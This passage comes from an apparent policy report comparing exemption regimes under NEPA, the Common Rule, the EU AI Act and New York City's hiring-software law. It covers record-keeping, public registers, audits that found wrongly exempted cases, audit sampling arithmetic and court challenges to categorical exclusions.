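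Developers would also need to report more than overall accuracy. If 950 of 1,000 projects are really exempt, a program that labels every project "exempt" is 95% accurate and misses all 50 that need review. A more cautious program might send 40 of those 50 to review, along with 100 exempt ones. Its accuracy would be only 89%, but most agencies should prefer it.

A language model could be especially good at the check that Iowa State's staff do by hand. It could compare an investigator's full description with the yes-or-no answers and flag any contradictions within seconds. The university could then check every study instead of a selection, and staff would read only the flagged ones.

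The same speed would help a proponent cheat. Someone with access to the model could keep rewording a description until the result was "exempt", without changing the study. A university could make this harder by saving every draft and sending a study to a human reviewer if its description changed after an exemption was refused. An AI provider that assesses its own product under Article 6(3) can try any number of wordings in private, and the authority will see only the last one.

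## Records and public registers of exempt cases

A provider may be able to reword its description of a product until the product looks exempt, and outsiders can then check only the final written version. A record made before the activity starts commits the proponent to a reason for the exemption, and publishing the record lets others question that reason. NEPA, the Common Rule and the AI Act differ widely in how much they require proponents to record and how much of that record the public can see.

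### An exclusion that nobody wrote down

In 1999 the US Department of the Interior extended 36 undeveloped oil leases off the coast of California, which would otherwise have expired. California sued, and the department argued that such extensions fell under a categorical exclusion. But it had no document from the time of the decision showing that anyone had considered the exclusion.

The Ninth Circuit ruled against the department in *California v. Norton* (2002). The judges reasoned that they could hardly tell whether an agency had applied an exclusion sensibly if nothing showed that it had applied one, and they refused to accept a justification produced afterwards. In ordinary cases, a brief statement that the agency is using an exclusion will often be enough. If there is substantial evidence that an override may apply, however, the agency must at least explain why it doesn't. The leases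 raised concerns about sea otters and a marine sanctuary, but the department hadn't explained why no override applied.

The court sent the decision back for a proper explanation, without finding that the extensions would do any harm. Writing even two sentences about sea otters in 1999 would have required an official to think about them, so the explanation had a practical purpose, even if a critic could call this a ruling about paperwork.

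The Eleventh Circuit took the same view in *Wilderness Watch v. Mainella* (2004). The National Park Service had been driving tourists through a wilderness area on Cumberland Island, Georgia, and the court would not let it rely on an exclusion that it hadn't invoked at the time.

### What US agencies record now

NEPA doesn't require agencies to document each use of a categorical exclusion. The Council on Environmental Quality wants brief reasons when an extraordinary circumstance is present, but agencies otherwise largely set their own rules. NIST's draft called for a record under only eight of its 18 exclusions. The Department of Energy began posting many of its determinations online in 2009, but no government-wide rule requires agencies to publish all of theirs.

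Agencies have a good reason not to document every exclusion, which is the staff time it would take. If an agency used exclusions 50,000 times a year and each note took 15 minutes, writing the notes would occupy about seven full-time staff, and much of their time would go to actions that plainly don't harm the environment, such as hiring a clerk. But nobody can count or sample decisions that left no record, which is partly why the usual figure of 95% for exclusions is only an estimate.

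Software could reduce the work of keeping records. CE Works, the tool being tested in Utah, produces a publishable record as staff make the decision. An agency could use a similar tool to log the exclusion, date and place automatically, and ask staff for written reasons only for the riskier categories.

### California's reward for publishing

In California, project proponents have a reason to make exemptions public, because filing a notice of exemption cuts the time in which opponents can sue from 180 days to 35. After a city or state agency approves an exempt project, it can generally choose whether to file the notice, a short form that describes the project, gives its location, cites the exemption and briefly states why it applies. Cities and counties file with the county clerk, who posts the notice for 30 days.

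Suppose a city approves a small block of flats on 1 March. If it files a notice on 4 March, opponents have until 8 April to sue. If it files nothing, they have until 28 August. A form that takes perhaps an hour gives the developer certainty almost five months sooner, and a bank might not lend until the deadline to sue has passed.

Filing a notice of exemption shortens the deadline for lawsuits to 35 days, which can protect bad decisions. In *Stockton Citizens for Sensible Planning v. City of Stockton* (2010), opponents of a Wal-Mart store sued about five months after the city filed its notice. They argued that the approval was so defective that the short deadline shouldn't apply. California's Supreme Court disagreed and held that a notice that is valid on its face starts the 35 days even if the decision behind it was flawed.

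That rule makes sense only if people see the notices. A neighbour who checks the clerk's postings every six weeks could miss both the notice and the deadline. The rule works better for organised opponents who watch for filings than for someone who first learns of a project when construction starts.

### Exempt research

The Common Rule has no public register of exempt studies. HHS recommends but does not require that the record of an exemption include the category or categories used, and that this information be available for oversight and audits. Officials dropped their 2015 proposal to make documentation compulsory.

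HHS advises institutions to set out how they will evaluate changes to exempt research, and naming the exemption category in the file makes those changes easier to evaluate. If a questionnaire study is recorded as exempt under category 2, a colleague can see at once that adding a cheek swab would end the exemption, whereas with only the word "exempt" on file, someone would first have to work out the original reasoning.

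A record that lists the category number can still omit the reason the study qualified. Category 2 may cover a survey because it is anonymous or because disclosure would be harmless, and an investigator who later decides to record names needs to know which reason applied. One extra sentence in the file would be enough to record it.

### The provider's written assessment

The European Commission wants the assessment that a provider must write under Article 6(4) of the AI Act to contain four elements:

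- the system's intended purpose
- why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which means identifying the listed use it falls under
- which of the four conditions applies, and why
- why the system doesn't profile people

The second element is useful because it requires a provider to admit that its product is, for example, a recruitment tool before arguing that it is harmless. The provider can't later claim that it never thought the high-risk list was relevant.

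The assessment isn't public, but the provider must have it ready whenever a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, asks for it. Under Article 77, as amended in July 2026, bodies that enforce fundamental rights can request documentation through that authority if they need it for their work. An equality body investigating a hiring tool could therefore probably obtain the assessment, but a rejected applicant could not use this route.

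### The dispute over registration

The AI Act of 2024 also required providers to enter each exempt system in an EU database, most of which is public. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have abolished this duty and kept only the private assessment.

The Commission argued that exempt systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden", and that authorities could still ask for the assessment. It also expected the amendments not to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they left the substantive requirements unchanged. Industry had been pressing for similar cuts. A month earlier, EAIF (2025), writing on behalf of European AI companies, had asked lawmakers to remove or narrow provisions that "add burden without safety gain".

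In January 2026, the EU's data protection board and supervisor warned that deletion would seriously weaken accountability and tempt providers to escape public scrutiny by claiming exemptions they didn't qualify for (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith lists further objections from their joint opinion, including that organisations buying AI systems would find it harder to check what they were getting.

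The objectors have the better argument, because the Commission's reasoning assumes that providers classify their systems correctly. Properly exempt systems pose little risk, but the register exists partly to help people find systems that are wrongly treated as exempt, and an authority can't ask for a product's assessment if it doesn't know the product exists.

Supporters of deletion could reply that a dishonest provider will write a bland entry or none at all, so most of the burden falls on honest providers. This is partly true, but an authority can also learn from a missing entry. If it finds a recruitment tool on sale that is registered neither as high-risk nor as exempt, it has good reason to investigate even before testing the tool.

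### What registration costs

The Commission estimated that its AI amendments would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. That estimate covers the whole proposal, including changes to technical documentation and oversight, so it can't be used as the cost of registration.

A rough calculation suggests that registration accounts for little of it. If providers register 10,000 exempt systems and each entry takes two hours at €50 an hour, the total is €1 million, or about 0.3% of the lower estimate. Even at ten hours per entry, the total would be only €5 million. Much of the work overlaps with the assessment, which the Commission never proposed to abolish. Providers would have other costs, such as keeping entries up to date and paying lawyers to check what they publish, but these would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

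The Commission didn't prepare an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the changes substantive and the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". The criticism is fair on registration, where a shorter form was an obvious alternative to compare.

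Lawmakers chose this option. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), circulated in February, restored registration but required less information, and called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The Parliament and the Council agreed in May to keep it, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The July regulation repeats the February wording almost exactly.

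### What the public entry still contains

Section B of the Act's Annex VIII set out nine fields for the original form, which Osborne Clarke reproduces. The amendment deleted two of those fields. The table combines the three fields for contact details.

| Field | Now | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details of the provider and anyone acting for it | Kept | Shows whom to ask |
| Trade name and any other identifying reference | Kept | Links the entry to a product on sale |
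| Intended purpose | Kept | Can be compared with the provider's advertising |
| Condition relied on under Article 6(3) | Kept | Can be compared with the stated purpose |
| Short summary of the grounds | Deleted | Would have given the provider's reasoning |
| Status, such as on the market or recalled | Kept | Shows whether the product is still in use |
| Member states where it is available | Deleted | Would have shown where to look for users |

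The best remaining check is probably to compare the entry with the provider's website, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional materials. If the entry describes a tool that organises CVs but the provider advertises that it will "find your ten best candidates", a journalist or competitor has grounds for a complaint without seeing the software.

Losing the summary of grounds matters because a provider can select "preparatory task" from the four conditions without revealing its reasoning. A sentence of explanation would give critics something specific to dispute, and a provider that had to publish one might think harder about whether it was true. The deletion saves providers little work, because they still have to write out their reasons for the private assessment.

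Entries for exempt systems no longer list member states, so an official in Portugal cannot tell from an entry whether anyone has sold the product there. Providers of high-risk systems still have to give this information. The form also has no field for the listed use, so anyone counting exempt recruitment tools must infer the use from each description.

Article 49(4) puts registrations for biometrics, law enforcement, migration and border control in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Entries there for exempt systems omit even the condition the provider relied on. The same provision still refers to the deleted field on member states, which looks like a drafting oversight.

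Nobody can yet say how well the register works, because providers should have no exemptions to register until the filter applies in December 2027.

### US inventories of government AI

Most American federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year. A 2020 executive order introduced this requirement, Congress later put it into law, and Memorandum M-25-21 continues it. The public inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It is broader than the EU's register, which covers only systems that fall under a listed high-risk use, because agencies generally list harmless uses as well as risky ones.

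In December 2024, the White House budget office published the first version of that year's combined inventory. It listed more than 1,700 AI uses at 37 agencies, which had classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The other 87% or so were not subject to the stricter requirements. A later version listed more than 2,100 uses. These figures predate M-25-21, whose "high-impact" category is similar but not identical to the rights-or-safety category used here.

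For the 2025 inventories, agencies could label an AI use as high-impact, not high-impact, or presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The last label is the closest American equivalent of a filtered system in Europe, because it marks cases where an agency departed from the official list. Researchers can go straight to these entries without reading thousands of others on uses such as meeting transcription and spam filtering.

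The public learns less about uses that agencies judge not to be high-impact. It can usually see the tool's name, purpose and stage of development, but the inventory's questions about testing, monitoring and appeals are meant for high-impact uses. If an agency wrongly classed a tool that summarises benefit claims as not high-impact, the inventory would show that the tool existed but probably not how often its summaries left something out.

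Inventories are also only as complete and accurate as the agencies' reporting. GAO found in 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies it examined had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Even a flawed inventory is useful, though, because auditors need a list from which to draw a sample.

### A sample entry

The entry below is for an invented product that sorts school applications by year group, based on one of the Commission's examples of a narrow procedural task. The lower rows contain material from the private assessment and from the deleted fields.

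A parent who found this entry could check that the stated purpose matches the condition. The system is harmless because it reads only one box on the form, but the parent could not see the provider's explanation of this.

| Item | Sample text | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Example Schools Software BV, Utrecht, with address and email | Anyone |
| Person submitting for the provider | None | Anyone |
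| Authorised representative | None, because the provider is in the EU | Anyone |
| Trade name | YearSorter, version 2 | Anyone |
| Intended purpose | Sorts applications for school admission into folders by the year group applied for | Anyone |
| Condition | Article 6(3)(a), narrow procedural task | Anyone |
| Status | On the market | Anyone |
| Listed use | Annex III, point 3(a), admission to education | Authorities, on request |
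| Why the condition applies | Reads the "year group" box and copies the form to one of 14 fixed folders. Doesn't score, rank or hide applications | Authorities, on request |
| Why there is no profiling | Makes no prediction or judgement about any child | Authorities, on request |
| Member states | Belgium and the Netherlands | No longer part of the entry |

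## Finding cases that were wrongly exempted

A written record makes it possible to find a wrongful exemption, but somebody still has to look. Outsiders have checked two schemes closely enough to give numbers, one covering oil and gas drilling on federal land and the other covering hiring software in New York City.

### Exclusions for oil and gas drilling

In 2005 Congress wanted companies to produce more oil and gas at home. Section 390 of that year's Energy Policy Act created five categorical exclusions, used mainly by the Bureau of Land Management, which manages about 261 million acres of federal land. They cover:

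1. disturbing less than five acres of ground, if the total on the lease is no more than 150 acres and an earlier environmental document analysed the site
2. drilling a well at a site where drilling took place in the past five years
3. drilling a well in a developed field, if a plan or environmental document from the past five years treated such drilling as reasonably foreseeable
4. laying a pipeline in a corridor that the government approved in the past five years
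5. maintaining "a minor activity", which doesn't include constructing or substantially renovating a building

The bureau told its staff not to check these cases for extraordinary circumstances. Environmental groups were challenging this reading of the law in court.

GAO's *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009) examines how the bureau used the exclusions in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. The bureau's field offices used them to approve about 6,100 drilling permits, 28% of the 22,000 they issued, and about 800 other actions. Headquarters had counted 1,149 fewer uses, mainly because many offices approved several wells on one form and recorded them as a single exclusion.

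The auditors drew a random sample of 215 decision documents and questioned field offices about the ones that looked wrong. They warned that the results can't be generalised, so the sample doesn't give an error rate for all 6,900 uses. The table shows the six ways offices broke the law.

| Violation | Cases found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approving several wells with one decision under exclusion 2 or 3 | 31 | Eight wells in Glenwood Springs, Colorado |
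| Using exclusion 2 or 3 for something other than an oil or gas well | 7 in the sample, and over 140 more in offices' summary data | Electrical lines |
| Starting work after the five-year limit | 3 | A 2007 pipeline in a corridor approved in 1994 |
| Using exclusion 2 where nobody had drilled before | 5 | Four documents stating that the company had drilled no other wells there |
| Using the maintenance exclusion for other work | 4 | Wells for storing natural gas |
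| Using exclusion 3 without a supporting environmental document | 1 | A well approved by the office in Jackson, Mississippi |

Officials at 85% of the sampled offices had also failed to follow the bureau's guidance. At 17 offices, some documents gave too little information for the auditors to tell whether the exclusion applied. One document from Vernal, Utah, relied on exclusion 3 without stating whether the well was in a developed field, which is one of that exclusion's main conditions.

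Some of these departures from the guidance did not make a wrongful exemption more likely. In 21 cases, staff checked for extraordinary circumstances when the bureau had told them not to.

### How serious the violations were

GAO found no sign that staff had deliberately evaded the law and attributed the violations to "honest mistakes" in applying a new law with unclear guidance. Many officials said a typical exclusion saved only a few hours of work, so staff had little to gain from cheating on a single case.

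Many of the violations were technical. The office that approved eight wells on one form might have complied by filling in eight forms, and all eight wells would still have been exempt. A case like that breaks the law but isn't a wrongful exemption, because the projects involved didn't need review.

Other violations may have mattered more. Some groups of wells could have needed an environmental assessment, from which the bureau and the public would have learned more about the wells' combined effects. Bureau officials said they would probably have approved the projects anyway. The auditors replied that the wells might have been drilled in different places or under different conditions. That is a fair answer, because a review can reduce harm without stopping a project.

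A check for violations can also miss a harmful case that complies with the law. An official in Pinedale, Wyoming explained that the exclusions let the office approve many wells one at a time without analysing their cumulative impact. Ordinary environmental review would have required that analysis because the well pads were close together. If each approval was lawful, an auditor who only compared decisions with the statute would find nothing wrong, even if the wells together did serious damage.

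The mistakes lasted partly because nobody at headquarters reviewed the field offices' decisions. Colorado's state office briefly reviewed such decisions but didn't notice that two of its field offices had misread the five-year limit. In Bakersfield, California, staff wrote new decisions by copying a recent one and changing the project details, which can pass an error from one document to the next.

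GAO recommended clearer guidance, standard forms and a plan for overseeing the field offices, and the Department of the Interior agreed. Standard forms would probably have prevented many of the technical violations. A form for exclusion 2 could require the date of the last drilling at the site and reject any date more than five years old.

### Employers that posted nothing

Field offices at least left documents for the auditors to read, but under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that decides its hiring tool isn't covered doesn't have to publish anything.

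For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 bias audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. At the time, 124 of the employers had no New York jobs on offer. Among the other 267, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices.

An employer can lawfully post nothing. Some employers don't use such tools, and others may email the notice after someone applies. The students couldn't see those emails because they didn't submit applications. One company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. An employer may also use a tool that falls outside the law's narrow definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

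But some employers do seem to evade the law. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. Employers have a reason to withhold an unfavourable audit, because it could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case. American regulators often compare the rates at which an employer selects applicants from different groups. If an employer selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, and anything below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

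Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet the auditors said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market failed this test. Employers may be publishing mainly the good results, or those who published may have unusually fair tools. One employer had removed an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers couldn't establish why because the employer didn't reply, but it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

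The 18 posted audits therefore don't establish a compliance rate. The rate would be 90% if only 20 of the 391 employers had a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. The city could narrow this range by requiring every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to post either an audit or a sentence explaining why the law doesn't apply. To evade the law, an employer would then have to make a false statement, which an inspector could check.

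### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had relied mainly on complaints and received very few.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

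The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and how companies posted the results. DLA Piper adds that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it assessed possible violations.

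These 17 are possible violations, and one company could account for several of them, but the gap between 1 and 17 still suggests that the department's inspectors were missing a lot. The gap isn't evidence about wrongful exemptions, because all 32 companies had published an audit and so had treated the law as applying to them. To find wrongful exemptions, the department would have had to visit companies that had published nothing and ask how they used their software.

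The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is unconvincing because the department had barely looked for any. The second is more reasonable, since New York has far more employers than the department could inspect.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more carefully and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. The changes should improve its handling of employers that publish audits or attract complaints, but it would still not check most employers that do neither.

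Sources disagree about whether the department could do more under the present law. *Null Compliance* says that enforcement depends on complaints and that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's findings, the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. At a minimum, the department could search job advertisements and software vendors' customer lists, which requires no special power.

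### Enforcement in 2026

The department has become more active since Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over as commissioner in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

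Enforcement of the city's hiring software law has had to compete with other priorities. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* reports that the new administration first targeted hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In *Local Law 25* (2026), the city council ordered a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. As of early December 2026, the city doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under the hiring law.

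The new analytics division could make the biggest difference by looking for employers that should have published an audit but didn't. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) points out that structured reviews can often detect violations that individual complaints don't.

### Five ways to find a wrongful exemption

Complaints cost a regulator little and can reveal harm that officials hadn't considered. But the person complaining has to know that a system exists and suspect that someone has misclassified it. A rejected job applicant usually sees only the rejection. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, but this right is of little use to people who don't know that software assessed them.

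Whistleblowers often know much more than an outside auditor could learn from a firm's written policy. For example, an employee may have heard a manager say that the software's score officially counts for 30% but that nobody who scores below 70 ever gets an interview. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. But regulators can't rely on whistleblowers, because a firm with a serious problem may have no employee who understands the rules and is willing to risk their career.

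Incident reports draw attention to cases that matter because they start with harm. But they arrive late, and someone has to connect the harm to the system. If an exempt system that sorts documents loses a medical letter and a benefit claim fails as a result, the applicant may blame the postal service. A regulator can also expect few reports from providers of exempt systems, who have no duty to file them.

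Targeted audits, in which officials choose cases that look suspicious, can find many wrongly exempted cases. GAO's random sample contained seven cases in which an office had used a drilling exclusion for something other than drilling, and GAO found more than 140 others in the offices' summary data. Headquarters could have found these with a spreadsheet, because exclusions 2 and 3 cover only drilling and the data showed which actions weren't drilling.

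Auditors can also check the exemptions an organisation gives itself. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that state auditors found the motor vehicles department had excluded its facial recognition system from AI oversight, although the state's guidelines clearly treated such systems as AI. The department disputed parts of the audit. Few drivers would have known enough to complain about the exclusion.

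A random audit usually finds fewer errors for the same effort, but it can find kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. GAO couldn't have learned from the offices' summary data that 95 documents lacked the required text about when an approval would expire, so someone had to read the documents. A well-designed random sample is also the only one of the five methods that gives a reasonable estimate of how common errors are.

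| Method | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Harm that people can see | Few people know that a system exists or is exempt |
| Whistleblower | False descriptions of how a firm uses a system | Depends on a willing insider |
| Incident report | Cases that have done serious harm | Comes too late for the first victims |
| Targeted audit | Finding many errors of a known kind | Misses cases that look ordinary |
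| Random audit | Measuring the error rate and finding new kinds of error | Catches few of the wrongful exemptions |

Random audits also need a complete list of cases. New York City still relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026), so an audit can't sample a tool that an agency leaves out. The EU's public register will list exempt systems, and Article 80 of the AI Act allows authorities to use it when deciding what to check. They would still need other ways to find providers that never registered.

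### What 100 random audits would find

Suppose a register contains 2,000 exempt systems and 5% of them, or 100, are wrongly exempt. A market surveillance authority chooses 100 systems at random and audits each one thoroughly. On average it will find:

100 × 0.05 = 5 wrongful exemptions

An audit of 100 exempted systems has about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that was wrongly exempted.

The authority can also estimate the overall error rate, though not very precisely. If it finds five errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, or 33 to 226 systems on the whole register. That is enough to rule out both that almost every exemption is correct and that a quarter of them are wrong.

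But the authority checks one system in 20, so the audit misses about 95 of the 100 wrongly exempt systems, and each provider has only a 5% chance of being caught.

Suppose a provider saves €100,000 by wrongly claiming an exemption. If the fine is €1 million, the provider's expected penalty is 5% of that, or €50,000, and it still comes out ahead on average. For cheating to lose money, the fine has to satisfy:

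0.05 × fine > €100,000

The fine must therefore be more than €2 million, or 20 times the saving. If a provider that is caught also has to do the work it avoided, it loses the €100,000 saving, so the fine only has to exceed 19 times that amount.

The authority could instead do more audits. With 1,000 a year, a provider would have a 50% chance of being caught, and a fine of just over twice the saving would be enough. But if each audit took two weeks of staff time, the authority would need about 45 full-time auditors instead of four or five.

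These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a wrongful exemption. In New York, the city found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17 possible ones. If inspectors recognised only one in 17 of the wrongful exemptions they examined, a provider's chance of being caught would fall from 5% to about 0.3%, and the fine would have to exceed 340 times the saving. Training inspectors may therefore deter more cheating than a larger sample or a heavier fine.

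Fines also do little to prevent honest mistakes, which GAO considered the main problem with the drilling exclusions. A random 5% audit can lead to the correction of many more of these mistakes than it finds. If 60 of the 100 wrongful exemptions result from the same misunderstanding of "preparatory task", the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The authority could then publish a correction, and providers that had misread the term in good faith could fix their own classifications without waiting for an audit.

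### Combining random and targeted audits

A market surveillance authority could find more wrongly exempted systems by checking providers' advertising first. Suppose officials search the websites of all 2,000 systems for words such as "rank", "score" and "best candidates", and flag 200 systems, including 60 of the 100 that are wrongly exempt. The other 40 are among the 1,800 systems that were not flagged. The table compares three ways of using 100 audits.

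| Plan | Wrongful exemptions found, on average | Chance of catching a flagged one | Chance of catching an unflagged one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random from the whole register | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 at random from the flagged systems | 30 | 50% | 0% |
| 70 from the flagged systems and 30 from the rest | about 22 | 35% | 1.7% |

Auditing only flagged systems finds six times as many errors as the random plan. But a provider could avoid being flagged by removing a few words from its website, and the authority would never learn that its search had missed 40 systems. Under the mixed plan, the authority gives up about eight of the 30 discoveries but learns something about the systems that look ordinary. With only 30 audits of those systems, it has roughly an even chance of finding at least one of the 40 in a given year, so it would need to combine several years of results before it could trust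 its estimate of how many the search misses.

The authority could also make systems that affect more people more likely to be audited. A wrongly exempted tool that screens two million job applicants deserves more attention than one that a single school uses to sort 300 forms. The authority can still estimate the overall error rate if it records each system's chance of selection and gives less weight to the systems it was more likely to pick. But the public entry in the EU register doesn't include the number of people affected, so the authority would have to ask providers for it.

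## Challenges in court and penalties for wrong exemptions

An audit that finds a wrongful exemption doesn't cancel the exemption. Under NEPA, cancelling one against the agency's wishes usually takes a lawsuit, which people outside the government can bring. In research, a federal office decides, and under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority does. The people affected have much less say in these decisions than under NEPA.

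### Who can sue under NEPA

NEPA gives nobody a right to sue, so challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. They must show that the agency's decision injures them, not just that they object to it. An environmental group normally shows injury through a member who uses the affected land. In *Oregon Wild v. United States Forest Service* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Oregon found it sufficient that the director of a group called GO Alliance had repeatedly visited one of the logging areas and planned to return within about a year.

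Challengers have six years to sue. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Corner Post*, that period starts when the agency's decision injures the plaintiff, which can be long after the agency made it. The Oregon case concerned an exclusion from 1992. Oregon Wild was too late because its predecessor had commented in 2006 on a project under the same exclusion. GO Alliance was formed in 2020, so it could still challenge the exclusion. Agencies can reasonably complain that no exclusion is ever settled, but a short deadline would protect old categories whose evidence nobody ever examined.

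### Challenging a category or one use of it

Plaintiffs can challenge one use of an exclusion or the category itself. To challenge one use, they argue that the project doesn't fit the category, that an override applies, or, as in *California v. Norton*, that the agency never recorded using the exclusion. If they win, only that project stops. To challenge the category, they argue that the agency never had good evidence for it, as in *Sierra Club v. Bosworth*, and a win can stop every future project that would have relied on it.

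The Oregon groups challenged the 1992 exclusion itself, which covered work to improve timber stands or wildlife habitat that involved no herbicides and no more than a mile of basic new road. The exclusion had no acreage limit, and the Ninth Circuit had refused to read one into it. The Forest Service had used it to approve three projects with up to 29,000 acres of commercial thinning combined.

In both kinds of case, the judge asks whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". The judge checks the agency's own record to see whether it considered the relevant factors and rationally explained how the facts led to its choice, but may not substitute a different choice. If two hydrologists disagree about whether a new drain will dry out a wetland, the agency can follow either one, provided it explains why. It will probably lose if it ignored the other's report.

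### What *Seven County* changed

*Seven County*, the case about an 88-mile railway in Utah, made court review more lenient. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) recounts that an appeals court had faulted the railway's regulator for failing to quantify the effects of the extra oil and gas production. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in May 2025. It told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an environmental review, as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". It added that a flawed environmental review doesn't always require a judge to cancel the project.

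Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result on a narrower ground. According to the Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, she thought the court should have relied only on the fact that the effects of the oil lay outside the regulator's legal authority.

The railway had gone through a full environmental impact statement, so the ruling doesn't directly settle how much deference an exclusion deserves. A judge reviewing an exclusion may have no analysis of the project to defer to, only the evidence the agency gathered when it created the category.

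Judge Michael McShane followed roughly this reasoning in the Oregon case. He accepted that the agency could choose what kind of evidence to rely on, but held that it had to produce some. In 1992 the agency had cited its experience and its monitoring of past projects without describing what either had shown about thinning. He also rejected the argument that checking each project for extraordinary circumstances could make up for the missing evidence, since an agency can't exempt projects whose impact is unknown and rely on later checks to assess it.

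McShane set the exclusion aside for all future decisions and cancelled the three approvals, but left existing timber contracts in place. He didn't find that thinning 16,000 acres would do serious harm. The Forest Service could still assess the projects, or use another exclusion that fits. His decision doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ruling Shows Court's Eagerness to Scrutinize Trump Logging Plans* (2026) expect conservation groups to use it as a model.

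Challengers have many exclusions to target. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) counts 195 adopted since the start of the administration. Where several agencies have adopted the same exclusion, one thin record from the 1990s could become a problem for all of them.

Agencies have also won since *Seven County*. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that in October 2025 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Army Corps of Engineers' use of an exclusion, though challengers argued that the projects were too big to qualify. The governing regulation allowed the exclusion if the Corps judged a project to be minor. The challenge was to one use of the exclusion, and the Corps could point to a decision it had made.

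### How often agencies win

Agencies win most NEPA cases, but none of these studies gives a reliable success rate for exclusions. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) examined 44 decisions that applied the Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling and found that agencies won over 80% of them. That is close to the rate of about 80% that Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found in 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, before the ruling. The ruling may still have had an effect, because the figures leave out weak cases that plaintiffs now decide not to bring.

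Danko and colleagues report a 100% success rate for exclusions in the federal appeals courts in 2025, but that rate is based on two cases. One was the Army Corps case. The other, about tourist flights over national parks, dealt only with the remedy, because the agencies had already lost on the exclusion itself in 2024.

Lawsuits over exclusions are also very rare. In the Breakthrough Institute's set of 387 appeals, 78% concerned impact statements or environmental assessments, so at most about 85 in ten years concerned exclusions. *Measuring the Burden* (2020) estimates that agencies use about 48,700 exclusions a year, and cites another estimate of 137,750. Even at the lower figure, fewer than one exclusion in 5,000 led to an appeal. Other cases will have ended in the trial courts without an appeal, but an official who applies an exclusion carelessly has little reason to expect a lawsuit.

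A challenger who does sue may win too late to stop the work. Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, a study of more than 1,400 cases, found that the median project spent 19 months in litigation. The institute favours cutting back such lawsuits, and Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) criticises the study for drawing sweeping conclusions from limited data. A crew can thin a small forest in one summer, so unless a judge orders a temporary halt, the trees may be gone before anyone rules on the exclusion. WilmerHale advises developers that starting construction can strengthen their argument against cancelling an approval.

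Congress may limit these cases further. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would write the deference required by *Seven County* into the statute and reduce judges' power to order more analysis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*.

### When an agency tried to tighten an exemption

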